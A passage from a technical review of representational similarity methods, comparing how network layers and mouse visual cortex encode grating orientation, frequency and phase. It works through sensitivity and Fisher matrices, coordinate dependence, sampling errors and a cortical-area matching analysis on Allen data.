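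The model results support this. Across the networks of Lima and colleagues, the average selectivity of the units correlated only weakly with how well a linear readout recovered orientation (0.31, just short of statistical significance). MouseNet matched the mouse's spread of selectivity more closely than VGG16 did, but it did no better in RSA. In the vision transformers, a linear readout explained more than 95% of the variance in orientation at every layer, even where orientation no longer organised the layer's responses.

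Selectivity can also change while a population carries nearly the same information. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that identifies what a mouse saw from Allen calcium recordings. They passed 64 of its internal values through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses them with 192 units and lets only a few be active at once. They then tested the units on 40 drifting gratings (eight directions at five speeds). The new units were much more selective, with a typical one active for 40% of the gratings, compared with 90% for a typical original unit. Yet the transformer's accuracy at identifying the direction fell only from about 45% to just above 40%, where chance is 12.5%.

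## How does the choice of grating coordinates affect a comparison?

The effect of the coordinates depends on whether the score uses derivatives. RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and regression compare responses to a set of gratings, so they use the coordinates only to choose the gratings and to match the rows of the two response matrices. Other scores use derivatives to measure how much a representation changes when orientation, spatial frequency or phase changes slightly. Even changing the unit of phase from cycles to radians can alter these scores.

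### From three numbers to an image

The parameterisation is the rule that turns orientation θ, log spatial frequency ρ and phase φ into a picture. For a sinusoidal grating it is

$$\psi(\theta,\rho,\varphi)(x,y) = L\Big[1 + c\,\cos 2\pi\big(2^{\rho}(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) + \varphi\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the brightness at the point (*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are in degrees of visual field from a chosen origin. *L* is the mean brightness and *c* is the contrast, which is 0.8 in the Allen protocol. The spatial frequency is 2^ρ cycles per degree, so ρ runs from −5.64 for the coarsest Allen grating to −1.64 for the finest. Raising ρ by one doubles the frequency, a change of one octave. Phase is in cycles. In this formula, θ is the direction in which brightness varies, and the stripes run at right angles to it.

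For a grating with θ = 0°, 0.04 cycles per degree and phase 0.25, the point 10° to the right of the origin is 0.04 × 10 + 0.25 = 0.65 of the way through a cycle. The cosine there is −0.59, so the brightness is 53% of the mean.

If *f* is the function from an image to a layer's responses, the layer's response to a grating with coordinates *s* = (θ, ρ, φ) is *h*(*s*) = *f*(ψ(*s*)). For a mouse, *f* is unknown, but the recordings give noisy estimates of *h* at the 120 sampled gratings.

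### Drawing the grating for a network

The formula uses degrees and a network's input is in pixels, so choosing the image width also sets the number of degrees per pixel. The finest Allen grating gets more than two pixels per cycle only if each pixel covers less than 1.56°, which limits an image 64 pixels wide to at most 100° of the visual field.

Past that limit, the program still draws a grating, but it differs from the one requested. If 64 pixels cover 120°, the finest Allen grating has 0.6 cycles per pixel. With vertical stripes, its pixel values are identical to those of a grating with 0.4 cycles per pixel whose phase runs in the opposite direction. At θ = 30°, they match those of a grating at about 148°. The network then receives orientations in an order that the mouse never saw, and the error can't be detected from the response matrix.

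A small field of view is a problem for coarse gratings. If the image covers only 25°, it contains only half a cycle of the coarsest grating, so changing the phase changes the image's average brightness. A unit that responds only to brightness would then appear to be tuned to phase.

For vision transformers, patch size also affects the comparison. If each patch covers 6.25°, a vertical grating at 0.16 cycles per degree fits exactly one cycle into each patch, so every patch has the same content. At 0.08 cycles per degree, horizontally adjacent patches have light and dark reversed. Doubling the frequency therefore changes how the patches relate to one another as well as how fine the stripes are. Changing the field of view moves this effect to other frequencies, so a comparison is worth repeating at two or three image scales.

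### Coordinates as labels

If the network and the mouse are shown the same gratings, the coordinates used to label those gratings don't affect RSA or CKA. Relabeling a phase of 0.25 cycles as π/2 radians, or a spatial frequency of 0.02 cycles per degree as −5.64 on a log2 scale, leaves every entry in the response matrix unchanged.

The coordinates still influence which gratings the experimenter shows. The Allen frequencies are evenly spaced in ρ. Five frequencies evenly spaced in cycles per degree over the same range would be 0.02, 0.095, 0.17, 0.245 and 0.32, and three of them would be in the top octave. Fine gratings would then make up more of the pairs in RSA and more of the entries in CKA's similarity tables, which could change both scores. The version of RSA in the vision transformer study also uses the coordinate values directly, because it correlates response distances with differences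 in orientation.

### The sensitivity matrix

A derivative-based comparison starts with the Jacobian, *J*(*s*). This matrix has one row per neuron or unit and one column per coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which one neuron's mean response changes as one coordinate changes. For 60 neurons and three grating coordinates it is 60 × 3. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the sensitivity matrix,

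$$G(s) = J(s)^\top J(s),$$

which is only 3 × 3, whatever the number of neurons. Geometers call it the pullback metric, because it carries distances between responses back to the space of stimuli. If the grating changes by a small step δ, the squared distance between the old and new responses is approximately δᵀ*G*δ.

The diagonal entries of *G* are the squared sensitivities to each coordinate alone. The off-diagonal entries show whether two coordinates change the responses in related ways. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) gives the example of an object's orientation and position. If their off-diagonal entry is zero, turning the object and moving it change the population's activity in perpendicular directions. If it is large, a small turn and a small shift have similar effects, and one can partly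 cancel the other.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average *G* over all stimuli and compare two systems' averages, *A* and *B*, with the affine-invariant distance. The calculation looks for directions *v* and numbers λ that satisfy *Av* = λ*Bv*. Each λ is the ratio of the two systems' squared sensitivities in its direction, and the distance combines the logarithms of these ratios:

$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln\lambda_i)^2}.$$

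Suppose that, in the coordinates (θ, φ), one system has the matrix diag(4, 1), with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and another has diag(1, 1). The ratios are 4 and 1, so the distance *d* is ln 4, or 1.39. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove that, for any mixture of small changes to the stimulus, the two systems' average squared sensitivities differ by at most a factor of *e*^*d*, which is 4 here. To get a similarity score, they divide *d* by the square root of the number of coordinates and take the exponential of the negative of the result, which gives 0.38. They also have a version that weights the sensitivities by neural noise.

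### Changing the units

Suppose a small step δ in the old coordinates equals *K*δ′, where δ′ is the same step in new coordinates. By the chain rule, the new Jacobian is *JK* and the new sensitivity matrix is

$$G' = K^\top G K.$$

The matrix itself therefore depends on the units, but the affine-invariant distance does not, as long as *K* is the same for every grating. If *Av* = λ*Bv*, then writing *v* as *Kv*′ and multiplying both sides by *K*ᵀ gives (*K*ᵀ*AK*)*v*′ = λ(*K*ᵀ*BK*)*v*′. The ratios λ don't change, so the distance doesn't either.

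This protection disappears if the analyst first divides each matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Researchers do this to remove overall sensitivity and compare only how it is divided among the coordinates. But the trace adds squared sensitivity per radian of orientation to squared sensitivity per cycle of phase, and the balance between the two depends on the units. Going from cycles to radians divides the phase entry by (2π)², or 39.5. For the two example systems, with orientation in radians throughout:

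| Unit of phase | One system | Other system | Full distance | Distance after dividing by trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cycles | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| radians | diag(4, 0.025) | diag(1, 0.025) | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| degrees | diag(4, 0.0000077) | diag(1, 0.0000077) | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In cycles, the normalised matrices are diag(0.8, 0.2) and diag(0.5, 0.5). Their ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so the normalised distance is the square root of (ln 1.6)² + (ln 0.4)², or 1.03. In radians, the ratios are 1.02 and 0.25, and the distance is 1.37. No unit is more correct than another here, so the normalised distance has no meaning unless the units are stated.

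Dividing each matrix by a root of its determinant avoids the problem, because a change of units multiplies both determinants by the same factor. With two coordinates, this is the square root, and the example systems are then 0.98 apart in any unit. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani mention this alternative but use the trace. In their gratings analysis, they express orientation in radians, frequency in octaves and phase in the Allen Institute's unit, which *Visual Stimuli* gives as a fraction, and they do not standardise these coordinates. Their trace-normalised results therefore apply to that particular set of units.

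Even their full distance depends slightly on the units, because they keep each matrix invertible by adding a small multiple of its trace to every diagonal entry. With the multiplier they use for the Allen data, 10⁻⁶, measuring phase in degrees would change the example distance only from 1.39 to 1.40. With the 10⁻⁴ they use for image networks, the distance would rise to 1.89, because the added constant would be large relative to the tiny phase entries. Choosing units that give the diagonal entries similar sizes avoids this.

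### From linear to logarithmic frequency

Some changes of coordinates stretch one part of the stimulus range more than another. Replacing spatial frequency by its logarithm is the obvious case for gratings. One octave covers 0.02 cycles per degree at the bottom of the Allen range and 0.16 at the top. If the frequency is *F* = 2^ρ, the squared sensitivities per octave and per cycle per degree are related by

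$$G_{\rho\rho} = (F\ln 2)^2\, G_{FF}.$$

Switching from linear spatial frequency to octaves only changes the units at a single grating, so it does not change the affine-invariant distance there. But the conversion factor varies with frequency, so the switch changes how much each grating contributes to an average. It increases the weight of the finest Allen gratings relative to the coarsest by a factor of 256.

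The choice of frequency coordinates can determine whether two systems appear identical or clearly different. In an invented example, one system has a squared sensitivity of 4 per octave at 0.04 cycles per degree and 1 at 0.16, while another has 1 at 0.04 and 4 at 0.16. In octaves, both average 2.5, so the distance between them is zero. In linear frequency, the value at 0.04 counts 16 times as much as the value at 0.16, so the averages are in the ratio 65 to 20 and the distance is 1.18.

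Using the logarithm of frequency is sensible for gratings because the experimenters spaced the frequencies logarithmically. But the choice still determines which gratings count most, and the affine-invariant distance cannot undo that after the matrices are averaged.

### Comparing first and averaging afterwards

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino avoid this problem by reversing the order. Their metric similarity analysis (MSA) compares the two sensitivity matrices at each stimulus and then averages the results. At each stimulus it uses the smallest and largest of the ratios λ:

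$$d_{\mathrm{SR}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}.$$

For diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 1), this is 1 − √¼, or 0.5. A change of coordinates transforms both matrices in the same way at any one stimulus, even if the transformation differs between stimuli. The ratios therefore stay the same, and so does the result of the comparison.

The average still needs weights. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino define it over a fixed measure on the set of stimuli, and they assume this measure matches how densely the set is sampled in the data. For gratings, equal weight per octave gives the top octave a quarter of the total, while equal weight per cycle per degree gives it just over half. The analyst must now choose the weights explicitly, and they no longer change when the coordinates do.

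MSA also discards some information by design. If one system is twice as sensitive as another to everything, all the ratios are equal and the distance is zero. The distance is still zero if that factor varies from one grating to the next. With a single coordinate, such as orientation alone, there is only one ratio, so the distance is zero for every pair of systems. With three coordinates, the middle ratio doesn't affect the distance.

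MSA depends only on distances measured *along* a set of responses, and those distances can stay the same when the set changes shape. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate this with a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled into a tube. Rolling doesn't stretch the sheet, so the sensitivity matrices are equal everywhere and the MSA distance is zero. But as the sheet gets longer and wraps around more times, a version of the Procrustes distance scaled to run from 0 to 1 approaches 1. They also construct the opposite case, in which tiny, rapid wrinkles barely move any response but greatly change the local sensitivities.

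They then applied MSA to networks that solve a task in two known ways. "Rich" networks start from small random weights and learn features suited to the task, while "lazy" networks start from large weights and stay close to their random starting state. Each network had 500 hidden units and learned to assign points in a disc to classes arranged like slices of a pie. Rich and lazy networks were almost perfectly similar under Procrustes. Under MSA, their similarity was low compared with that between networks of the same kind trained from different random starts. Most of the difference lay near the boundaries between classes, where the rich networks had stretched their representations.

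Networks trained in the rich and lazy regimes differ in what they can do. Brandon and colleagues trained networks to combine two angles by a logical rule and held out part of the range of angles. Only the rich networks gave correct answers in the held-out range. The difference between regimes also shows up in scores other than MSA. When Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino varied the regime, the number of classes and the random start one after another, MSA ranked the pairs of networks in the same order as Procrustes, RSA and a nonlinear form of CKA, but separated the pairs much more widely.

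They also show that this nonlinear CKA is related to sensitivity matrices. It measures similarity between responses with a bell-shaped function of their distance. When that function is very narrow and the stimuli are very dense, CKA becomes an average that depends on the determinant of the mean of the two sensitivity matrices. This can give odd results. Systems with the matrices diag(4, ¼) and diag(4, 4) both score 0.8 against diag(1, 1), although the first redistributes sensitivity between the coordinates and the second only increases sensitivity equally in both. MSA gives distances of 0.75 and 0, respectively.

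A test by Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani suggests that using only the extreme ratios can make a comparison less accurate when there are many coordinates. They tried to match each layer of a small image network to its counterpart in a copy trained from a different start. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With small image changes in 16 random directions, a reduced version of MSA succeeded in 15% of cases, while the affine-invariant distance, also calculated image by image and then averaged, succeeded in 74%. They caution that this is not a full test of MSA. With three grating coordinates, using only the extreme ratios leaves out just one ratio.

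For mouse data, the greater obstacle is that MSA needs a derivative at every stimulus. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that this usually means fitting a smooth model to densely sampled responses, whereas RSA and CKA work on sparse data. The Allen grid is sparse, and taking derivatives from it causes several errors specific to gratings. The error figures in the next three subsections are calculations from the grating formula, not published measurements.

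### One grating, two sets of coordinates

Turning a grating by 180° brings its stripes back to the original angle but reverses the direction in which phase moves them. In the formula, the term in *x* and *y* changes sign, and since cos(−*a* + *b*) equals cos(*a* − *b*),

$$\psi(\theta + 180^\circ, \rho, \varphi) = \psi(\theta, \rho, -\varphi).$$

At a fixed frequency, gratings can be laid out on a rectangle, with orientation along one side and phase along the other. Opposite edges represent the same gratings, so they can be joined. The phase edges join directly, since a full cycle returns the same grating, but the 0° and 180° orientation edges match only after one of them is flipped. Joining both pairs this way makes a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside. Without the flip, the result would be a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

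Swindale (1996), in *Visual cortex*, describes Tanaka's argument that the receptive fields of simple cells, each with its own orientation and phase, form a Klein bottle. Swindale called the demonstration elegant but saw little compelling evidence that phase varies systematically across the surface of the cortex. Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, state that a family of small image filters also forms a Klein bottle. They checked this by sampling 500 filters and applying persistent homology, a method that counts the holes in a cloud of points by growing a neighbourhood around each point and recording which holes last. The holes matched those of a Klein bottle.

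The flip matters when an analyst estimates a slope at the edge of the orientation range. To estimate the slope at 0°, the analyst needs the responses at 30° and −30°. The protocol has no grating at −30°, so the analyst uses 150°. But a grating at −30° with phase 0.25 is the same as a grating at 150° with phase 0.75. If the analyst uses the response at 150° with phase 0.25 instead, the grating's light and dark stripes are swapped, and a neuron sensitive to phase would appear to have a steep slope in orientation when it has none.

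Phases 0 and 0.5 are unaffected because reversing them gives the same grating. The error therefore affects the other two of the four phases at two of the six orientations (0° and 150°), or 20 of the 120 gratings. Writing the grating with a sine instead of a cosine changes which phases are affected, but not how many. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe their orientation differences as circular but do not mention reversing the phase where orientation wraps around.

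### Slopes from a coarse grid

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani estimate slopes from the mouse data with centred differences. For the phase slope at each grating, they subtract the response at a phase a quarter-cycle lower from the response at a phase a quarter-cycle higher, then divide by the half-cycle between them. They do the same for orientation and log frequency, using the neighbouring values on each side. They exclude the lowest and highest frequencies from the average because each has a neighbour on only one side, which leaves 72 of the 120 gratings.

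A centred difference underestimates the slope of any curve that bends between the sampled points. Suppose a tuning curve is a cosine that repeats *k* times over the full range of a coordinate, called its *k*th harmonic, and the samples are a fraction *q* of that range apart. The estimate is then the true slope multiplied by

$$\frac{\sin(2\pi k q)}{2\pi k q}.$$

With four phases *q* is ¼, and with six orientations over 180° it is ⅙:

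| | 1st harmonic | 2nd harmonic | 3rd harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase, 4 samples | 64% | 0% | −21% |
| Orientation, 6 samples | 83% | 41% | 0% |

The negative value means the estimated slope has the wrong sign. Since the sensitivity matrix uses squared slopes, even a neuron whose response varies with phase as a pure first harmonic contributes only 41% of its true phase sensitivity.

If every neuron in both systems had only a first harmonic in phase, this loss would not affect the full affine-invariant distance, because it would act like a change of phase unit. Real neurons vary more than that. For example, a neuron might respond equally to a grating and its light-dark reversal but differently at the phases in between, producing a second harmonic with responses of 1, 0, 1 and 0 at the four phases. The centred difference at each phase then compares two equal responses, so the neuron appears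 completely insensitive to phase. RSA and CKA would register the variation, because the neuron's response alternates from row to row.

Comparing adjacent phases instead recovers 90% of a first-harmonic slope and 64% of a second-harmonic one, but it estimates the slope halfway between the sampled phases. For orientation, more of the slope is lost when neurons are sharply tuned, because a narrow tuning curve contains more of the higher harmonics. A population can therefore look less sensitive to orientation partly because its neurons are more sharply tuned.

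Software can compute a network's exact derivatives, but the mouse's have to be estimated with centred differences. Comparing the two directly would introduce a difference that comes from the method. It is fairer to show the network the same 120 gratings and estimate its derivatives in the same way. Comparing these estimates with the exact derivatives then shows how much the coarse grid has distorted the network's matrix.

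### Turning a grating about a distant point

A full-screen grating turns about one point, usually the origin of the formula. At that point, turning the grating changes only the angle of the stripes. Elsewhere the stripes also sweep past. At a distance *R* from the centre, a turn of Δθ can shift the local phase by up to 2*FR* sin(Δθ/2) cycles. For a neuron whose receptive field is 20° away, a 30° turn gives these shifts:

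| Spatial frequency (cycles per degree) | Largest phase shift (cycles) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 0.16 | 1.7 |
| 0.32 | 3.3 |

At the finest frequency, up to three whole cycles can pass through the receptive field between one sampled orientation and the next. A phase-sensitive neuron might respond strongly to one grating and weakly to the other only because of where the stripes fall. Similarly, changing the frequency from 0.16 to 0.32 cycles per degree can shift the phase by 3.2 cycles at the same distance.

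The grid is too coarse to capture changes this fast. If a neuron's response varies by ±1 with local phase, the true slope of its response with respect to orientation can reach 40 per radian at this distance. A centred difference can't exceed 1.9 per radian, because it divides the difference between two responses, which is at most 2, by 60° (1.05 radians). Neurons whose responses don't depend on phase are not affected.

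Measured sensitivity to orientation depends on what the analyst holds constant while the orientation changes. Holding phase constant at the centre of the screen gives a different result from holding it constant at the neuron's receptive field. Moving the phase origin is a change of coordinates that mixes orientation, frequency and phase. It doesn't affect a comparison at a single grating that uses exact derivatives with respect to all three coordinates, but it does affect one that uses orientation alone. If phase is held constant at the centre of the screen, two populations with identical tuning could differ in apparent orientation sensitivity just because one has receptive fields further from the centre.

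### A circle in mouse V1

Sampling orientation much more densely shows a structure that the Allen grid is too coarse to establish. In *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) reanalysed calcium recordings, typically of around 19,000 neurons, in which each mouse saw stimuli at random angles over the full 360°. They grouped the angles into bins of about 3° and used persistent homology to find the shape of the population's responses. The responses formed a circle, so population activity returned to its starting state as the stimulus angle completed a full turn. This held for several kinds of grating and for a small cartoon picture. In one low-contrast recording, the method found two circles.

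The result depended on how they measured distance. With straight-line distances between responses, most recordings appeared to have more than three holes. The circle emerged when they linked each response to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. This approximates the length of the path that the responses trace as the stimulus turns, which the sensitivity matrix also gives:

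$$\text{length} = \int \sqrt{G_{\theta\theta}}\; d\theta.$$

Relabelling the angles, even unevenly, does not change this length. Ordinary RSA uses straight lines between responses, but Beshkov and colleagues conclude that the responses lie on a strongly curved path, so a straight line between two distant responses may pass through activity patterns that the population never produces.

The static gratings also show the effect of the Klein bottle's flip. Their phase was fixed at a quarter-cycle, so a half-turn swapped light and dark, and only a full turn restored the original grating. At phase 0, a half-turn would have restored it. When Beshkov and colleagues selected neurons that responded alike to stimuli 180° apart, the responses formed a closed circle over a half-turn. For neurons that preferred one of the two stimuli, the responses no longer formed a closed circle when the angles were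 limited to a half-turn.

Recovering the circle reliably took about 1,000 neurons and more than 60 angles. Beshkov and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of the Allen drifting gratings, which had only eight directions. That analysis often found circles, but it also found many shapes that were more complicated. The Allen static gratings have six orientations. Testing whether V1's responses to orientation and phase together form a Klein bottle would be harder still. If phase had to be sampled as densely as orientation, a single spatial frequency would require about 1,800 gratings (30 orientations over a half-turn and 60 phases), compared with 24 in the Allen protocol.

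## Can sensitivity to small grating changes identify a cortical area?

Sensitivity to small grating changes can only partly identify a cortical area. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani summarised how well the neurons in each Allen imaging recording distinguish slightly different static gratings, then looked for the most similar recording from another mouse. The match came from the same visual area 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% when they used CKA and 16.7% by chance. Their method did no better than CKA at identifying depth within V1. They compared recordings with each other and, in separate tests, networks with each other, but they did not compare a network with a mouse recording.

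### From telling two gratings apart to the Fisher matrix

The method starts from a task in which a mouse sees one of two slightly different gratings, with coordinates *s* and *s* + δ, and an observer must decide which one was shown from the population's response on a single trial. Let Δμ be the difference between the mean responses to the two gratings. Let Σ be the noise covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are each neuron's trial-to-trial variance and whose other entries measure how each pair of neurons varies together across trials.

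A linear readout with weights *w* separates the two means by *w*ᵀΔμ, and its own noise has variance *w*ᵀΣ*w*. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. They favour reliable neurons and cancel noise that neurons share. With these weights, the squared ratio of separation to noise, called *d*′², is

$$d'^2 = \Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

For a small step, Δμ is approximately *J*(*s*)δ, where *J* is the matrix of response slopes. Substituting this gives

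$$d'^2 \approx \delta^\top F(s)\,\delta, \qquad F(s) = J(s)^\top \Sigma^{-1} J(s).$$

The Fisher matrix *F* is the sensitivity matrix with the inverse noise covariance in the middle, and for gratings it is still 3 × 3. If the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance for both gratings, no nonlinear readout can do better than the best linear one.

The noise term can change the result a lot. Suppose two neurons each have a noise variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5. Rotating the grating slightly might raise both mean responses by 1, or raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1. The unweighted sensitivity is 2 in both cases, but *d*′² is 1.33 in the first and 4 in the second, where subtracting one response from the other removes much of the shared noise. An ideal observer would be right 72% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second.

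Each diagonal entry of *F* is the *linear Fisher information* about one coordinate. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the inverse of the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate. For example, an orientation entry of 16 per squared radian means this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 radians, or about 14°.

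### What the alignment score guarantees

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average *F* over the gratings and compare two systems' averages using the affine-invariant distance *d*. With *k* coordinates, their Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score is

$$\text{S-RAS} = e^{-d/\sqrt{k}}.$$

It equals 1 when the two matrices are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

They chose the average Fisher matrix *F* because it determines performance on every task that is a mixture of small steps δ. If *C* is the average of δδᵀ over the mixture, the average *d*′² is tr(*CF*). A summary with less information than *F* would not be enough, because performance on these tasks also determines *F*. With three coordinates, *F* can be calculated from six tasks, three that change one coordinate each and three that change two at once.

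As with the unweighted sensitivities in the previous section, the two systems' average *d*′² on any task can differ by at most a factor of *e*^*d*, because the ratio of the two averages is a weighted average of the ratios λ, none of which can exceed this limit. With three coordinates, an S-RAS of 0.9 means that the averages differ by at most a factor of 1.2 on every task. At 0.8 the factor is 1.5, and at 0.5 it is 3.3.

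The systems may disagree much less than this limit allows. For two coordinates and the matrices diag(4, 4) and diag(1, 1), the limit is a factor of 7.1, but the systems differ by a factor of 4 on every task. The guarantee also applies only to averages over the gratings. Two systems could still score 1 if one were best at horizontal gratings and the other at vertical ones.

### How the Allen comparison worked

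The analysis used the imaging survey, in which each experiment covers one plane in one area of one mouse. One part compared the six visual areas, and the other compared four depths within V1.

1. For every trial, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani subtracted the baseline from the response. They averaged the results for each of the 120 gratings to get the condition means.
2. They subtracted the condition mean from each trial and pooled what was left over all 120 gratings to estimate one noise covariance per experiment. They then applied *shrinkage*, which blends the measured covariance with a simpler one that has equal variances and no correlations. This makes the inverse more stable.
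3. They estimated the slopes by finite differences, as described in the previous section, and averaged *F* over the 72 usable gratings. This average represented the experiment.
4. They kept the number of cells equal by drawing 60 at random from each experiment for the area comparison and 45 for the depth comparison. They repeated the draw 100 times, recalculated the means and covariance each time, and averaged the resulting matrices.
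5. Each experiment then served as a query. They ranked all the experiments from *other* mice by S-RAS and recorded whether the top one had the same area or depth label. The share of correct matches is the top-1 accuracy.

Equal cell counts are necessary because larger populations carry more information. The increase isn't simply proportional to size, so dividing by the number of cells wouldn't fully correct for it. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded 273 to 386 V1 neurons at a time while mice watched drifting gratings. They found that the information in *N* neurons followed

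$$I_N = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{cN} + \dfrac{1}{I_\infty}},$$

where *c* is the information each neuron would add without a ceiling and *I*∞ is the ceiling. They estimated that reaching 95% of the ceiling takes tens of thousands of neurons. If the number is 38,000, then 300 neurons carry about 4.5 times as much information as 60, not 5 times. When they shuffled trials to remove the noise that neurons share, information rose in proportion to the number of neurons.

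### How often the match was right

| Method | Areas | Depths within V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Fisher matrix divided by its trace | 0.259 | 0.397 |
| CKA | 0.288 | 0.483 |
| Unweighted sensitivity matrix | 0.222 | 0.293 |
| Chance | 0.167 | 0.250 |

The Fisher matrix identified areas better than both CKA and the unweighted matrix. Both differences were statistically significant in a permutation test that compared the methods query by query (corrected p = 0.0008 for CKA). The test may overstate the certainty somewhat because the same experiments appear as candidates for many queries. CKA was slightly better at identifying depths.

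Much of the success in identifying areas came from weighting by noise, since the unweighted matrix did little better than chance. The result also depended on overall sensitivity. When Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani removed overall sensitivity by dividing each matrix by its trace, accuracy for areas fell from 0.458 to 0.259, slightly below CKA. CKA also ignores overall scale, so when neither measure used it, the Fisher matrix was no better at finding the nearest match.

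Overall sensitivity may distinguish areas only because they differ in how many cells respond reliably. Higher areas in the survey have a larger share of cells that don't respond reliably to any stimulus, so 60 cells drawn from AM will usually include fewer responsive ones than 60 from V1. A match between two AM recordings might show only that both contain many unresponsive cells. Repeating the search with the trace alone, or with the share of responsive cells, would test this. Neither is among the baselines that Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe.

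How sensitivity is divided among coordinates does carry some information about area. They also measured the probability that a pair of recordings from the same area scores higher than a pair from different areas, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.604 for the trace-divided Fisher matrix and 0.567 for CKA. They then trained a classifier on CKA, RSA, regression and decoding scores to decide whether two recordings came from the same area. On the same kind of scale, the classifier reached 0.589, which rose to 0.646 when they added the trace-divided Fisher score and to 0.632 when they added the trace-divided unweighted score instead. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the noise covariance.

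Removing overall sensitivity lowered the accuracy of identifying cortical depth only from 0.466 to 0.397, so how sensitivity is divided among coordinates seems to matter more for depths than for areas. One might expect a larger drop, because *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity* (O'Herron, Levy and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of responsive V1 cells nearly doubled from upper layer 2 to layer 4, and that the size of the responses doubled too.

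The depth labels are also confounded with cell type. Siegle and colleagues explain that the imaging survey used mouse lines that make the fluorescent protein only in particular kinds of neuron, some of which are confined to particular layers. Excluding the query's own mouse still leaves other mice of the same line, so a correct match for depth could be a match for cell type. Searching within a single line that labels cells at several depths would separate the two.

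### Noise in the slopes

The Fisher matrix is easy to overestimate. Kanitscheider and colleagues showed that simply inserting measured means and covariances into the formula gives too high a value when trials are limited. For two gratings a distance Δθ apart, with *T* trials of each and *N* neurons, their corrected estimate is

$$\hat I = \frac{2T-N-3}{2T-2}\; \hat I_{\text{plain}} - \frac{2N}{T\,\Delta\theta^2}.$$

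The multiplier corrects for the bias from inverting an estimated covariance. With 60 neurons and 50 trials it would be 0.38, so an uncorrected estimate using only the trials of those two gratings would be too large by a factor of 2.6. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani largely avoid this problem by pooling about 6,000 trials.

The subtracted term corrects for the bias from squaring noisy slopes, which pooling the covariance doesn't reduce. Noise adds about 2*N*/*T* to *d*′², which is 2.4 for 60 cells and 50 repeats. Sixty cells whose responses didn't depend on the grating would therefore appear to tell two gratings apart with 78% accuracy. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe no correction for this bias.

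The addition is nearly the same for every recording with equal numbers of cells and trials, so it can't produce a false difference between areas. But it makes all recordings look more alike, which may hide real differences. In the unweighted matrix, the addition also depends on how noisy each recording is, which may partly explain why that matrix performed so poorly.

It also makes the reliability figures hard to interpret. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani split each experiment's trials in half, calculated a Fisher matrix from each half and compared the two with S-RAS. The average score was 0.941 for the area comparison and 0.932 for the depth comparison. Noise adds the same amount, on average, to both matrices. A rough calculation that treats the noise as Gaussian and independent across trials gives a score of about 0.95 for 60 cells with no tuning. High agreement between halves is therefore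 weak evidence that the matrices mostly reflect tuning. The above-chance matches are better evidence, because this kind of noise carries no information about which area a recording came from.

The split-half correction for noisy RSA distances would work here too. But the resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues when the true sensitivity is weak, and S-RAS would then need further adjustment.

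### Do fewer coordinates work better?

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani repeated the search with every subset of the three coordinates, which gives seven versions. Some did better than the full set:

| Coordinates | Areas | Depths within V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, frequency and phase | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Frequency and phase | 0.500 | |
| Orientation and phase | 0.486 | 0.569 |

A plausible explanation is that sensitivity to orientation varies as much among recordings of one area as it does between areas. Every coordinate contributes to the distance between two recordings, so including orientation sensitivity would then mostly add noise to the ranking. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani suggest a similar explanation.

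However, they report no statistical test of the differences between subsets, and they picked the best ones after seeing the results of all seven on the same recordings, which tends to inflate the best scores. If there were 100 independent queries, an accuracy of 0.46 would have a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the gain of 0.042 for areas. A paired test could detect smaller differences, so the gain might still be real. The gain of 0.103 for depths is more promising, but it has the same selection problem. Choosing the subset using half of the mice and measuring its accuracy on the other half would show whether the gains are real.

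Every subset in the table includes phase, which the four-phase grid measures worst of all the coordinates. The results therefore can't yet show that areas differ mainly in their sensitivity to phase, or that orientation is unimportant for telling them apart.

### Noise that changes with the grating

The derivation of *F* assumes that the noise stays the same when the grating changes, and the analysis uses one covariance for all 120 gratings. Recordings of mouse V1 contradict this assumption. In *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) examined spike counts from 31 mice in the Allen Brain Observatory and found that both the size of the noise and the way it was shared across neurons changed with grating orientation.

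If the covariance changes with orientation, then for Gaussian noise the full Fisher information is

$$I(\theta) = \mu'^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu' + \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\left[\left(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'\right)^2\right],$$

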